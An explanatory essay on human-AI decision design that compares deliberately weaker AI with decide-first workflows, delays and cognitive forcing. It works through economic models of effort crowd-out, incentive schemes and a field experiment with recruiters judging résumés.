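# Asking the human first: decide-first workflows and cognitive forcing as alternatives to a deliberately weaker AI

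## Ways to keep a human thinking when an AI gives advice

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to review a case, such as a scan or a loan file, and recommend a decision to the person who makes it. That person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, which she can only do if she still looks at the case herself. Some economists would give her a less accurate AI so that she has to keep looking. Designers of human-computer interfaces would mostly leave the AI's accuracy unchanged and instead change how she gets the advice, for instance by asking for her judgement first or by delaying the advice.

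For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job, and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations on whom to interview. Suppose a recruiter takes five minutes to read a résumé properly and spots every mistake the AI makes. She finds an error for every 20 minutes of reading if the AI is wrong about one candidate in four, but only one for every 100 minutes if it is wrong about one in twenty. As the AI improves, she therefore has less reason to read carefully, and at some point she starts accepting its recommendations without checking them.

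*Effort crowd-out* is the fall in human effort caused by good AI advice, or by the mere expectation of it. For a busy recruiter, following an AI that is right nineteen times in twenty is a decent policy. But her employer is paying her to catch the twentieth case, and to notice whatever she can see in a résumé that the AI cannot.

### Counting the mistakes

*Overreliance* means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when the human and the AI work together. *Engagement* is the person's own work on a case, which researchers measure by time spent, information looked up, the quality of the person's unaided judgment or the number of AI errors the person catches.

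The table below shows 100 invented résumés under three arrangements. The choice is yes or no, so a recruiter who rejects wrong advice always reaches the right answer.

| | Full-strength AI, advice shown at once | Full-strength AI, recruiter judges first | Weaker AI, advice shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| – she follows it | 81 | 76 | 68 |
| – she rejects it (underreliance) | 4 | 9 | 7 |
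| AI wrong | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| – she follows it (overreliance) | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| – she rejects it (error caught) | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 85 | 84 |

Judging first halves her overreliance, from 12 of the 15 wrong recommendations to 6, but the team gains only one correct decision. This is because she also rejects more good advice, and there is far more good advice than bad. When the AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, each percentage point of underreliance loses the team 0.85 of a correct decision, while each point of overreliance loses 0.15. A design can therefore greatly reduce overreliance and barely change team accuracy.

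The weaker AI's column is also easy to misread. The team using it caught 16 errors, compared with nine for the team using the full-strength AI, but the shares caught were close (64% of 25 and 60% of 15). The team with the weaker AI also got nine more decisions right than its AI would have alone, but its total of 84 was still below the 85 the full-strength AI would have got right alone.

Errors are harder to count when people have more than two options, because they can reject an AI's wrong suggestion and then make a different mistake. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked participants to choose from lists of about ten ingredients and counted such cases separately, as human error.

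The simple count also records overreliance when the advice changed nothing, as when the recruiter already had the wrong candidate in mind and the AI agreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two newer measures that avoid this problem. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

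Both measures require a recorded first answer. Experimenters usually get one through the judge-advisor procedure, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes in three stages: the person makes a prediction, the AI gives advice, and the person makes a final decision. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this type. Much of the laboratory evidence on how people treat AI advice therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer before they saw any. Because this procedure is itself one of the disputed remedies, the evidence may well understate how closely people would follow advice that was on the screen from the start.

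### The designs

In the usual *advice-first workflow*, the AI's advice is on the screen when the person begins the case. Every method for keeping the person thinking changes this workflow in some way.

A *deliberately weaker AI* is one built or chosen to be less accurate than it could be, so that people keep putting in effort. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues made the theoretical case for this, and Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains that a better AI can leave a firm worse off if its employees respond by trying less.

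In a *decide-first workflow*, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice and may then revise it. The hope is that she will form her own view before the advice can influence it, and that a disagreement will make her curious. The obvious way around this is to enter a *token first answer*, a judgment made without effort only to unlock the advice.

With a *delay*, people wait a fixed time for the advice and don't have to do anything in the meantime. For 30 seconds, Buçinca and colleagues showed a message that the AI was processing the image. They reasoned that people would form a hypothesis while they waited and then check the advice against it.

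*Advice on request* shows the AI's recommendation only when the person clicks a button. Buçinca and colleagues reason that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them, and may engage more with an explanation they asked for. Someone who clicks immediately on every case still sees the advice before thinking the case through, as in the advice-first workflow.

*Withheld advice* means that in some cases the person never sees the AI's prediction, or sees only a coarser version. This needs a *disclosure policy*, a rule for what the person learns about the prediction in each case. *Selective automation* is a similar approach in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Both approaches can sort cases in the same way, but under selective automation nobody has to pay attention to the easy ones.

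*Selective uncertainty* leaves the advice in place and adds a warning only where the AI's confidence is low. The person can focus her effort on the flagged cases, which helps only if they include most of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues included such a warning in the ordinary designs they compared with their forcing designs, because it doesn't interrupt the person.

### Where cognitive forcing comes from

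A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision to make the person think analytically. Buçinca and colleagues brought the term into the design of AI advice with their experiment on three examples: the decide-first workflow, the delay and advice on request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) have since extended the idea to generative AI. In their design, users must answer questions about an AI's plan for a writing task before they can review the draft.

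Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry of Dalhousie University argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments stem from errors in thinking, and that doctors can learn strategies to stop themselves in time. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) places these strategies in a wider group of forcing functions that differ in how much freedom they leave. The strictest make a mistake impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. If-this-then-that rules are less strict, and encouragement is looser still. Checklists also belong to the group and have the best results in it. A list of five procedures, backed by reminders, brought a lasting fall in bloodstream infections from catheters, and a surgical safety checklist reduced deaths and complications.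 Other forcing functions slow people down, such as a planned time-out in the operating room.

The closest precedent for the decide-first workflow is what Croskerry and colleagues call exposure control. Some emergency physicians assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes, and some discourage colleagues from telling them a diagnosis before they have formed their own impression. In 2013, Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published examples.

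Results are weaker when doctors have to do the forcing mentally. Croskerry and colleagues cite minor effects from teaching it. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results: one group of medical students made no fewer diagnostic errors on computer-based cases after such training, while mental health professionals in a randomised trial did better on written cases of paediatric bipolar disorder. I think most designers of AI tools would say this should worry them less than it first seems to, because a trained doctor must remember to stop and think, whereas an interface can keep the advice off the screen. But the success of the catheter checklist should not reassure them much, because that list told doctors what to do, while a decide-first screen only tells the recruiter to decide, not how.

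Cognitive forcing is based on *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). System 1 relies on rules of thumb and handles most everyday thinking. Buçinca and colleagues use the theory to explain why people rarely weigh each AI recommendation. People instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. They may also take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. A forcing function interrupts people before they settle the matter by rule of thumb, giving them a chance to use System 2.

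The main criticism is of the assumption that errors start in fast thinking and that slow thinking corrects them. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of medical trainees, calls this the prevalent view in medicine but notes a controversy over how far a lack of knowledge is to blame instead. Slowing down does not supply missing knowledge, so if the recruiter cannot tell from a résumé who is good at mathematics, she will still be guessing after an extra minute. Fast thinking is also often good. Croskerry and colleagues say that it generally serves people well, and Buçinca and colleagues count the pattern-matching of experienced people as part of their expertise.

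The choice between the two remedies seems to depend more on whether people rely too much on AI by choice or out of habit. The recruiter in the opening example made a choice, having roughly worked out that reading was not worth the effort. Consistent with this, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If effort is a choice of this kind, an interruption doesn't change the recruiter's reasons, and she will type a token first answer and move on. A weaker AI does change them, because reading now turns up more errors. If inattention is a habit, interrupting it may be enough, and there is no need to make the AI worse. Probably both happen, in proportions that vary with the person. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence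 by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who were less inclined to effortful thinking.

### Two meanings of "full accuracy"

Changing the interaction leaves the model untouched, so its predictions are as accurate as before. But the outcome for a patient or a job applicant depends on how well the person and the AI decide together. No design guarantees that they will do at least as well as the AI would have done alone, because the person can always overrule good advice.

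*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, using Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone outperformed the human alone, the team did worse than the AI by a wider margin (*g* = −0.54). When the human was better, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46).

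In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The experiments they analyzed appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved a great deal since, so there are probably more tasks now where, as with the hotel reviews, AI alone does better than a person working with it.

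A deliberately weaker AI gives less accurate advice from the start, and people have to make up the difference through their own effort. A decide-first workflow doesn't weaken the advice, but final decisions may still be less accurate if people cling to their first answers.

### A fair test

A fair comparison of the remedies would randomly assign people from one pool to groups. For each design, one group would work with a full-strength AI, and another group would use a weaker AI in the ordinary advice-first workflow. A further group would see the full-strength AI's advice at once, to show how much effort the remedies could restore. All groups should see the same cases and know equally well how accurate their AI is, because people who don't know their AI is weak have less reason to work harder.

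The experimenter would then compare effort, errors caught, team accuracy and time. Errors caught should be measured as a share of the AI's errors, for the reason illustrated by the invented résumés, and team accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the full-strength AI alone. Extra time can be a sign of effort, but it is also a drawback. A 30-second delay adds 30 seconds to every case whether or not anybody thinks during it, so longer times under that design are not evidence of engagement. A decide-first workflow also takes the recruiter extra time on every case, including the 85 in which the AI was right as well as the 15 in which it was wrong.

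The two experiments that did most to start this debate each tested half of the comparison between weakening the AI and changing when its advice appears. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy but not the timing of its advice. Buçinca and colleagues varied the timing, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time in every condition. Comparing their results requires assuming that professional recruiters choosing candidates and online participants swapping ingredients in a meal respond to advice in much the same way.

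## What formal models predict for a weaker AI and for asking the human first

The economic case for a weaker AI rests mainly on two small models. Both treat effort crowd-out as a deliberate choice by a worker who weighs effort against reward. Neither model includes a decide-first rule, but one can add such a rule to each and work out what this worker would do. The extensions and worked numbers below come from putting simple rules and values into the published formulas, and do not appear in the papers.

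### A worker who knows the AI is behind her

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives either a worker or an AI the final say over which project to choose. One project is best for the employer, worth B to the employer and βb to the worker. Another is best for the worker, worth b to her and αB to the employer. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and picking a project blindly risks a loss so large that both would rather do nothing. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two sides' interests agree, with 1 meaning that they want the same thing.

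The employer first decides whether the worker or the AI has the final say. The worker then chooses her effort e, which lowers her payoff by g(e) and is also her probability of finding out what the projects are worth. The AI finds this out with probability E, with no loss of payoff, and the worker knows E when she chooses e. Then the side without the final say reports what it has found, and the side with the final say chooses.

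If the worker has the final say, she gets b when her own search succeeds. When it fails, she falls back on the AI's find, which is there with probability E and is worth βb to her. Her expected payoff is eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e), and she raises her effort until

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The term Eβ is the value of the backstop. The better the AI, and the more its choice suits her, the less she gains by searching herself. If the AI has the final say, the condition becomes (1 − E)b = g′(e), and her effort is the same or lower, because her find now counts only when the AI has found nothing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in an article on this research, describes the result of letting an AI overrule a hiring manager as "an unmotivated manager".

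For example, let α, β and B all equal 1, so that both sides want the same project and it makes no difference who has the final say. Let b = 0.8 and g(e) = e²/2. The worker's effort is then 0.8(1 − E). Without an AI, she finds the right project 80% of the time, which is worth 0.80 to the employer. An AI with E = 0.5 cuts her effort to 0.4, and the employer gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the employer is worse off even though the AI is free and solves half of all cases. With these values, the employer benefits from the AI only if E exceeds 0.75.

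Athey and colleagues describe two kinds of AI that an employer might choose to get more effort from the worker. An *unreliable* AI has the final say, but the employer keeps E below what the technology allows so that the worker keeps searching in case the AI finds nothing. An *antagonistic* AI leaves the final say with the worker and is biased towards projects she dislikes, which makes her keener to find her own. Suppose the AI with E = 0.5 always proposes a project worth 0.8 to the employer but only an eighth of b to the worker. Her effort rises to 0.75, and the employer gets 0.85, more than with an unbiased AI or none. The bias raises her effort only because she has the final say. When the AI has it, her effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a bias in what it finds doesn't change how hard she searches.

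A moderately weaker AI is the employer's best choice only if the worker's effort responds sharply to the AI's quality over a narrow range. With the cost function used here, the employer's payoff falls and then rises as E increases, so the best choice is always either the strongest AI available or none. But if the worker's effort fell from 0.9 to 0.1 as E went from 0.5 to 0.6, the employer would get 0.95 from the weaker AI, 0.64 from the stronger one and at most a little over 0.90 from none. Athey and colleagues prove that an employer always wants the better AI if the worker's interests are far enough from its own, or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. To weaken an AI by the right amount, an employer would therefore have to know how its own staff respond.

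### Moving the advice earlier or later

A decide-first rule changes nothing in this model, because the worker already searches before the AI reports. She puts in less effort because she expects the AI to find what she misses, no matter how long after hers its report arrives. At E = 0.5, the employer still gets 0.70.

In this example, the employer and the worker both do better when the worker hears from the AI before she chooses her effort than when she decides first. In the half of cases where the AI has found the right project, she has nothing left to do. In the other half, she knows the AI won't find it for her, so her effort returns to 0.8. The employer gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, and the worker's own payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.56.

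The employer can also reach 0.90 while keeping the worker's search first, by paying her a bonus for projects she finds herself. Her incentive is 0.4 too low, so a bonus of 0.4 for each one restores her effort to 0.8. The bonus costs 0.32 on average, so the employer keeps only 0.58 if it is simply added to her pay. If the employer lowers her fixed pay until she is just as well off as before, the net cost falls to 0.08 and the employer keeps 0.82.

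| Arrangement | Worker's effort | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AI with E = 0.5, reports after she has searched | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| The same AI, biased against her tastes | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The same unbiased AI, with her own finds rewarded separately | 0.80 | 0.90 before the cost of the reward |
| The same unbiased AI, reports before she searches | 0.80 in the half of cases it leaves open, otherwise none | 0.90 |

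A decide-first rule records the worker's answer before the AI reports. The employer can then tell her own finds apart from the AI's, which it must do to reward her for them.

The success of the advice-first arrangement depends on the generous assumption that the AI, except in the biased version, either finds the right project or reports nothing, so the worker always knows which cases need her. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. An AI that recommends the wrong candidate as confidently as the right one doesn't show the worker which cases need her.

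### A recruiter who sees a score

Alongside his experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua built a model in which the AI's advice can be wrong. Each candidate is either good or not, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have density a·s^(a−1) and the others' have density a(1 − s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. When a = 1, both densities are flat and the score carries no information. As a grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and the others' near 0.

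The recruiter earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can decide from the score alone, or she can pay an effort cost C, between 0 and 1/2, and learn the truth for certain. If p is the share of good candidates, Bayes' rule gives her the probability that this candidate is good:

P = s^(a−1)p / [s^(a−1)p + (1 − s)^(a−1)(1 − p)].

She checks a candidate when P is between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.2, for example, she doesn't check a candidate who is 90% likely to be good, because following the score earns her 0.9 on average and checking earns her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the candidate is only 70% likely to be good, following the score earns her 0.7 on average, so she checks.

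Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that the team's accuracy is U-shaped in the AI's precision. An AI that knows nothing makes the recruiter check every candidate, so every decision is right. A perfect AI makes every decision right without her. In between, she leaves some candidates unchecked and some of those decisions are wrong. The table shows the figures for p = 1/2 and C = 0.2. (The paper's printed formula uses P as the accuracy of a confident rejection, where it should use 1 − P. The figures here use the corrected version.)

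| Precision a | AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% of candidates | 1.000 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 0.960 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 0.963 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 0.988 |

The U is shallow, with a lowest point of about 0.956 where the AI alone is right about 80% of the time. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AIs that were right about 75% and 85% of the time, and the formula gives 0.960 and 0.959 for those accuracies. With these values, the model predicts almost no difference between his weaker and stronger AI.

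The prediction changes completely if the recruiter cannot see how sure the AI is. Suppose it gives only a yes or a no and is equally reliable on every candidate. She then checks everyone if its accuracy is below 80% and nobody if it is above. The team therefore makes no mistakes with a 75% accurate AI but is right only 85% of the time with an 85% accurate one. The weaker AI has this 15-point advantage only if the accuracy below which she starts checking lies between 75% and 85%. A more diligent recruiter would check everyone with either AI, and a less diligent one would check nobody. Showing her the stronger AI's graded score would recover most of the loss without weakening the AI, raising the team's accuracy from 85% to 95.9%.

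Dell'Acqua proves that in his model *algorithm aversion*, which he defines as underestimating the AI's accuracy, makes the team more accurate, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more often. If the AI's precision is 3 but she believes it is 2, the team's accuracy rises from 0.963 to 0.992. With an AI whose precision really was 2, the team's accuracy would be only 0.960. An employer who wants more checking would do better to understate the AI's accuracy than to reduce it, but that would mean misleading staff, who may find out after a few weeks of feedback.

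### Why a token first answer pays

If the employer requires a first answer before the score appears, the recruiter can either check the candidate properly before answering or enter a token answer and wait for the score.

At a = 2, checking first gives her 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. If she enters a token answer, she sees the score and is back in the ordinary advice-first workflow. She then checks the 60% of candidates whose scores are unclear. She is right 96% of the time, and subtracting an average of 0.12 for checking leaves her with 0.84. The token answer gives her 0.04 more, so she enters one every time, and the decide-first rule only adds an extra click.

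The rule becomes less effective as the AI improves. A recruiter who checks first still earns 0.80, but one who gives a token answer earns 0.91 at a = 3 and 0.98 at a = 5. The recruiter's own checking also falls furthest when the AI is strongest.

This changes if the first answer counts towards her pay. A guess is right half the time, while an answer based on checking is always right. A bonus r for each correct first answer gives her 0.80 + r for checking first and 0.84 + r/2 for guessing. Checking first is better for her when r is above 0.08. The bonus has to exceed 0.22 at a = 3 and 0.35 at a = 5, but it never has to exceed 2C, or 0.40, however good the AI becomes. The recruiter gives her first answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI's accuracy does little to weaken this incentive.

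The employer can pay such a bonus only if it knows the right answer in at least a sample of cases. If it doesn't, it could pay the recruiter when her first answer matches the AI's later advice. At a = 2, a recruiter who checks agrees with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one who guesses, so a bonus above 0.16 would be enough. Over time, though, this would teach her to predict the AI, which would prepare her poorly for correcting it.

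### What happens when effort is imperfect or comes in degrees

Both the U-shape and the token-answer result depend on how effective effort is. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort reveals the truth every time, and he notes that less effective effort would turn the U into a J. Suppose checking makes the recruiter right 90% of the time at the same cost of 0.2. The team's accuracy is then 0.90 at a = 1, 0.87 at a = 2, 0.92 at a = 3 and 0.98 at a = 5. Accuracy still dips, but it is now highest with the strongest AI.

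Sincere first answers are also harder to get from this recruiter. If she checks first at a = 2 and later defers to the AI when it is more than 90% sure, the team is right 91% of the time, compared with 87% under the ordinary workflow. But she now loses 0.08 by checking first, and because her first answers are sometimes wrong even when she checks, it takes a bonus of 0.20 to persuade her. Algorithm aversion is no longer harmless, because she may overrule the AI when it is more likely to be right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption of perfect effort rules out this mistake.

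His model also treats effort as all or nothing. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) instead let a person choose how much to find out after seeing the AI's advice, and the effort this takes depends on how much uncertainty she removes. They judge the result by the quality of her final decision, without subtracting that effort. They prove that AI advice never lowers this quality when the truth can take only two values, such as a good or a bad candidate. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt had shown the same in 2024 for a narrower case.

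A recruiter who finds it worthwhile to investigate until she is 90% sure will continue to 90% if the AI leaves her 70% sure, and stop if it leaves her 95% sure. Either way she ends up at least as sure as she would have been alone. In Dell'Acqua's model, becoming certain takes a fixed amount of effort. The recruiter would make that effort without the AI, but she stops at 85% if the AI brings her that far. The U-shape thus seems to come from the fixed effort, and the case for a weaker AI in a yes-or-no decision depends on whether checking is more like running a single decisive test or like reading until satisfied. Reading a résumé looks more like the second.

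With three or more possibilities, an AI can again make decisions worse, even if people can vary how much effort they make. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild (30% likely), unsuitable for treatment (60%) or severe (10%). Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 in the three cases. Without an AI, she investigates, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. With an AI that identifies every severe case perfectly, she no longer finds it worth investigating whether the remaining patients are mild or unsuitable, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are then worth 0.300 on average, about 18% less, although she is better off herself because she saves the effort.

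Middling advice is the danger here as well. Chen and colleagues prove that if some AI signal makes decisions worse, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

Requiring this doctor to investigate before the AI reports wouldn't help, because she would enter a token first answer here too. If she knows that the AI will later pick out every severe case, anything she learns beforehand is useful only for separating the other two conditions, and she has already shown that she doesn't think that is worth the effort. Under this example's assumptions about effort, getting the same information before the AI's report is never easier than getting it afterward.

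### Paying people to think for themselves

An unrewarded first answer fails in both models, so the outcome depends largely on what employers can reward. Most would start by paying for correct final decisions, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises it to any payment based on the observed accuracy of the worker's output. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and earns a fixed rate per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes can only slow this growth.

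Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. On a small random share of tasks, called *sentinel tasks*, the employer knows the right answer, has the AI display a wrong one, and pays workers a bonus for correcting it. A worker who can't tell which tasks are planted has to check them all. In their example, a worker catches an error with probability e at an effort cost of e²/2. To get e = 0.8 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an employer paying for final accuracy has to offer 16 per correct answer, or about 15.84 per task. If the employer instead plants errors in another 5% of tasks and pays 16 for each one corrected, the cost is about 0.64 per task and stays there as the AI improves.

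This scheme in effect makes the AI deliberately weaker on a few chosen tasks, where the employer already has the answer and loses nothing if the worker misses the error. It also rewards workers for checking the AI's output, whereas a bonus for first answers rewards them for judging the case without the AI. An employer could use both. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data but assumed how workers would respond, so it remains unclear whether real workers would spot the planted errors, or would begin to distrust good advice after seeing several bad examples.

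In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on paying people to solve cases themselves. In their model, a person can accept the AI's advice or solve the case at an effort cost λ. She earns γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one (a different β from the one in the authority model). She accepts the advice whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus λ/(γ + β). She therefore sometimes accepts advice she knows is worse than her own judgment. A bonus for solving the case correctly removes this bias if it equals λ divided by her chance of being right.

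They then gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they solved the picture independently. The third also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only to pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

With either bonus, people accepted the AI's advice without trying the picture themselves much less often. They did so on 51% of pictures without a bonus, 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat one and 65.3% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus helped most on pictures where people tended to outperform the AI, raising accuracy there from 50% to 57%. People also worked more slowly with the targeted bonus, completing about 24 pictures in the time limit,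 compared with 25 without a bonus and 27 with the flat one.

The flat bonus seems to have failed partly because people gamed it. They chose to solve the picture and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of this must have been honest agreement, since a person who solves a picture correctly will often match the AI. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve pictures just to collect the money.

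Participants could do this because the AI's advice was on the screen when they made their choice, so the experiment did not test a decide-first workflow. A recruiter who has not yet seen the advice cannot copy it, though she could copy another AI's. A flat bonus for first answers would still reward independent work on the wrong cases, because it would pay for effort on every candidate, including the many on whom the AI is very unlikely to be wrong.

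### When it is worth insisting

In Dell'Acqua's model, a decide-first rule with an adequate bonus gives perfect decisions, but it can require more effort than the added accuracy is worth. At a = 2, the recruiter's effort is 0.20 per candidate if she checks everyone first, compared with 0.12 if she checks only the unclear ones. The extra 0.08 of effort raises accuracy by 0.04. If the employer bears the cost of her time and values a correct decision at 1, as she does, the employer should want her to leave clear cases unchecked.

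Insisting on a first judgment makes sense when the employer, or whoever is affected by the decision, has more at stake than the worker. If the employer pays for the extra effort, a correct decision must be worth more than 2 to the employer at a = 2, more than 4 at a = 3 and more than about 15 at a = 5. The harm to a patient from a missed cancer may well be hundreds of times the effect on the doctor's pay, so a hospital could reasonably require a first judgment even with a very good AI, but a firm sorting routine applications probably could not.

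Even with higher stakes, checking everything is rarely the best rule. Suppose a correct decision is worth 2 to the employer at a = 2. Leaving the recruiter to her own rule and making her check everyone then both yield 1.80 per candidate after subtracting effort, while making her check only the candidates about whom the AI is less than 90% sure yields 1.82. At a stake of 10, checking everyone yields 9.80 and the best selective rule yields only slightly more, while leaving her to her own rule yields 9.48. Requiring a first answer on every candidate is therefore a reasonable approximation to the best selective rule when the stakes are very high, or when the employer doesn't trust the AI's confidence scores enough to select by them.

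### Reasons to answer sincerely without a bonus

In these models, people care only about being right and how much effort they spend, and they respond only to the information in the advice. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, criticise many theoretical models for treating human responses as independent of how the advice is presented. In their framework, the designer chooses what to show people and learns from data how that choice affects their answers. The framework allows asking first to have a real effect, but does not explain why people would put effort into an answer that earns them nothing.

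Such a reason has to outweigh what the recruiter gains by giving a token first answer. At a = 2 that gain is only 0.04, a fifth of the effort the model assigns to checking one candidate. A little pride in her own judgment could outweigh it, and so could curiosity about whether she will beat the AI, provided that she eventually finds out who was right. At a = 5 the gain is 0.18, nearly the whole effort of checking, and curiosity seems unlikely to be enough by the thirtieth résumé of the afternoon.

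Habit works differently, because a recruiter who has always read the résumé before deciding doesn't reconsider each time whether reading it is worth the effort. She could keep this routine with a decide-first screen, but an advice-first screen would break it. This is a reason to introduce the decide-first rule along with the AI, before people learn how much reading they can skip. It is unclear how long the habit would last, since she is better off each time she skips the reading.

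Delaying the advice could also encourage the recruiter to check first, since she has to wait anyway and can use the time. At a = 2, she prefers to check first once the wait lowers her utility by more than 0.04, assuming she can check while she waits. If she can look at her phone instead, the wait lowers her utility only a little and the argument fails.

Accountability is the most obvious motive besides pay, but it can discourage a worker from switching to a better answer. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who gives a first answer, sees the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and decides whether to switch. In one version an evaluator scores only her accuracy, and in another the score also depends on how often she switched to the AI's answer. If the evaluator holds switching against her, she has a reason to keep her first answer even when the AI is more likely to be right.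 An employer who records first answers in order to reward good ones can also use that record to see how often she switched.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found this kind of loss in an experiment with the same sequence of first answer, advice and revision. Participants knew the AI was 85% accurate, but concern about their image made them follow it 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell. The answers they kept instead were right only about 25% of the time. The experiment deliberately used a task in which extra effort brought little benefit, so that any change would come from the revision stage. It therefore shows that being judged can make people stick to a first answer, but leaves open whether it would make them think harder before giving one.

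## The recruiter field experiment on weaker and stronger AI

In the models, weakening an AI helps only if people respond strongly to modest differences in its accuracy. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is the main evidence on whether they do, and any alternative to weakening the AI has to match its results.

### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's experience, and they charged $40.25 an hour on average. He paid each for one hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 that rose with accuracy. For each of 44 applications, the recruiters had to decide whether the candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview. They could choose as many candidates as they liked.

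The applications came from the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), which tests the math skills of a representative sample of adults in 24 countries. Dell'Acqua could therefore check each decision against a real test score. Recruiters saw a name and buttons that opened parts of the CV, such as education, and the website recorded their clicks and the time they took.

He randomly divided the recruiters into four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The other three each had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them which in their instructions. The near-perfect AI reported the true answer. The other two came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict the same scores. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones, so a firm might realistically end up with either.

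Each recruiter first judged 4 applications alone and then 8 with her assigned AI, if she had one. After each of these 12 decisions, she learned whether she had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which she judged under the same conditions but without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

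Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Dell'Acqua combined this rating with whether the decision was correct to give a score from 1 (wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (correct and extremely confident). He says he preregistered both this score and the number of correct decisions.

### What happened

The table adds each AI's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

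| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Final decision agrees with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

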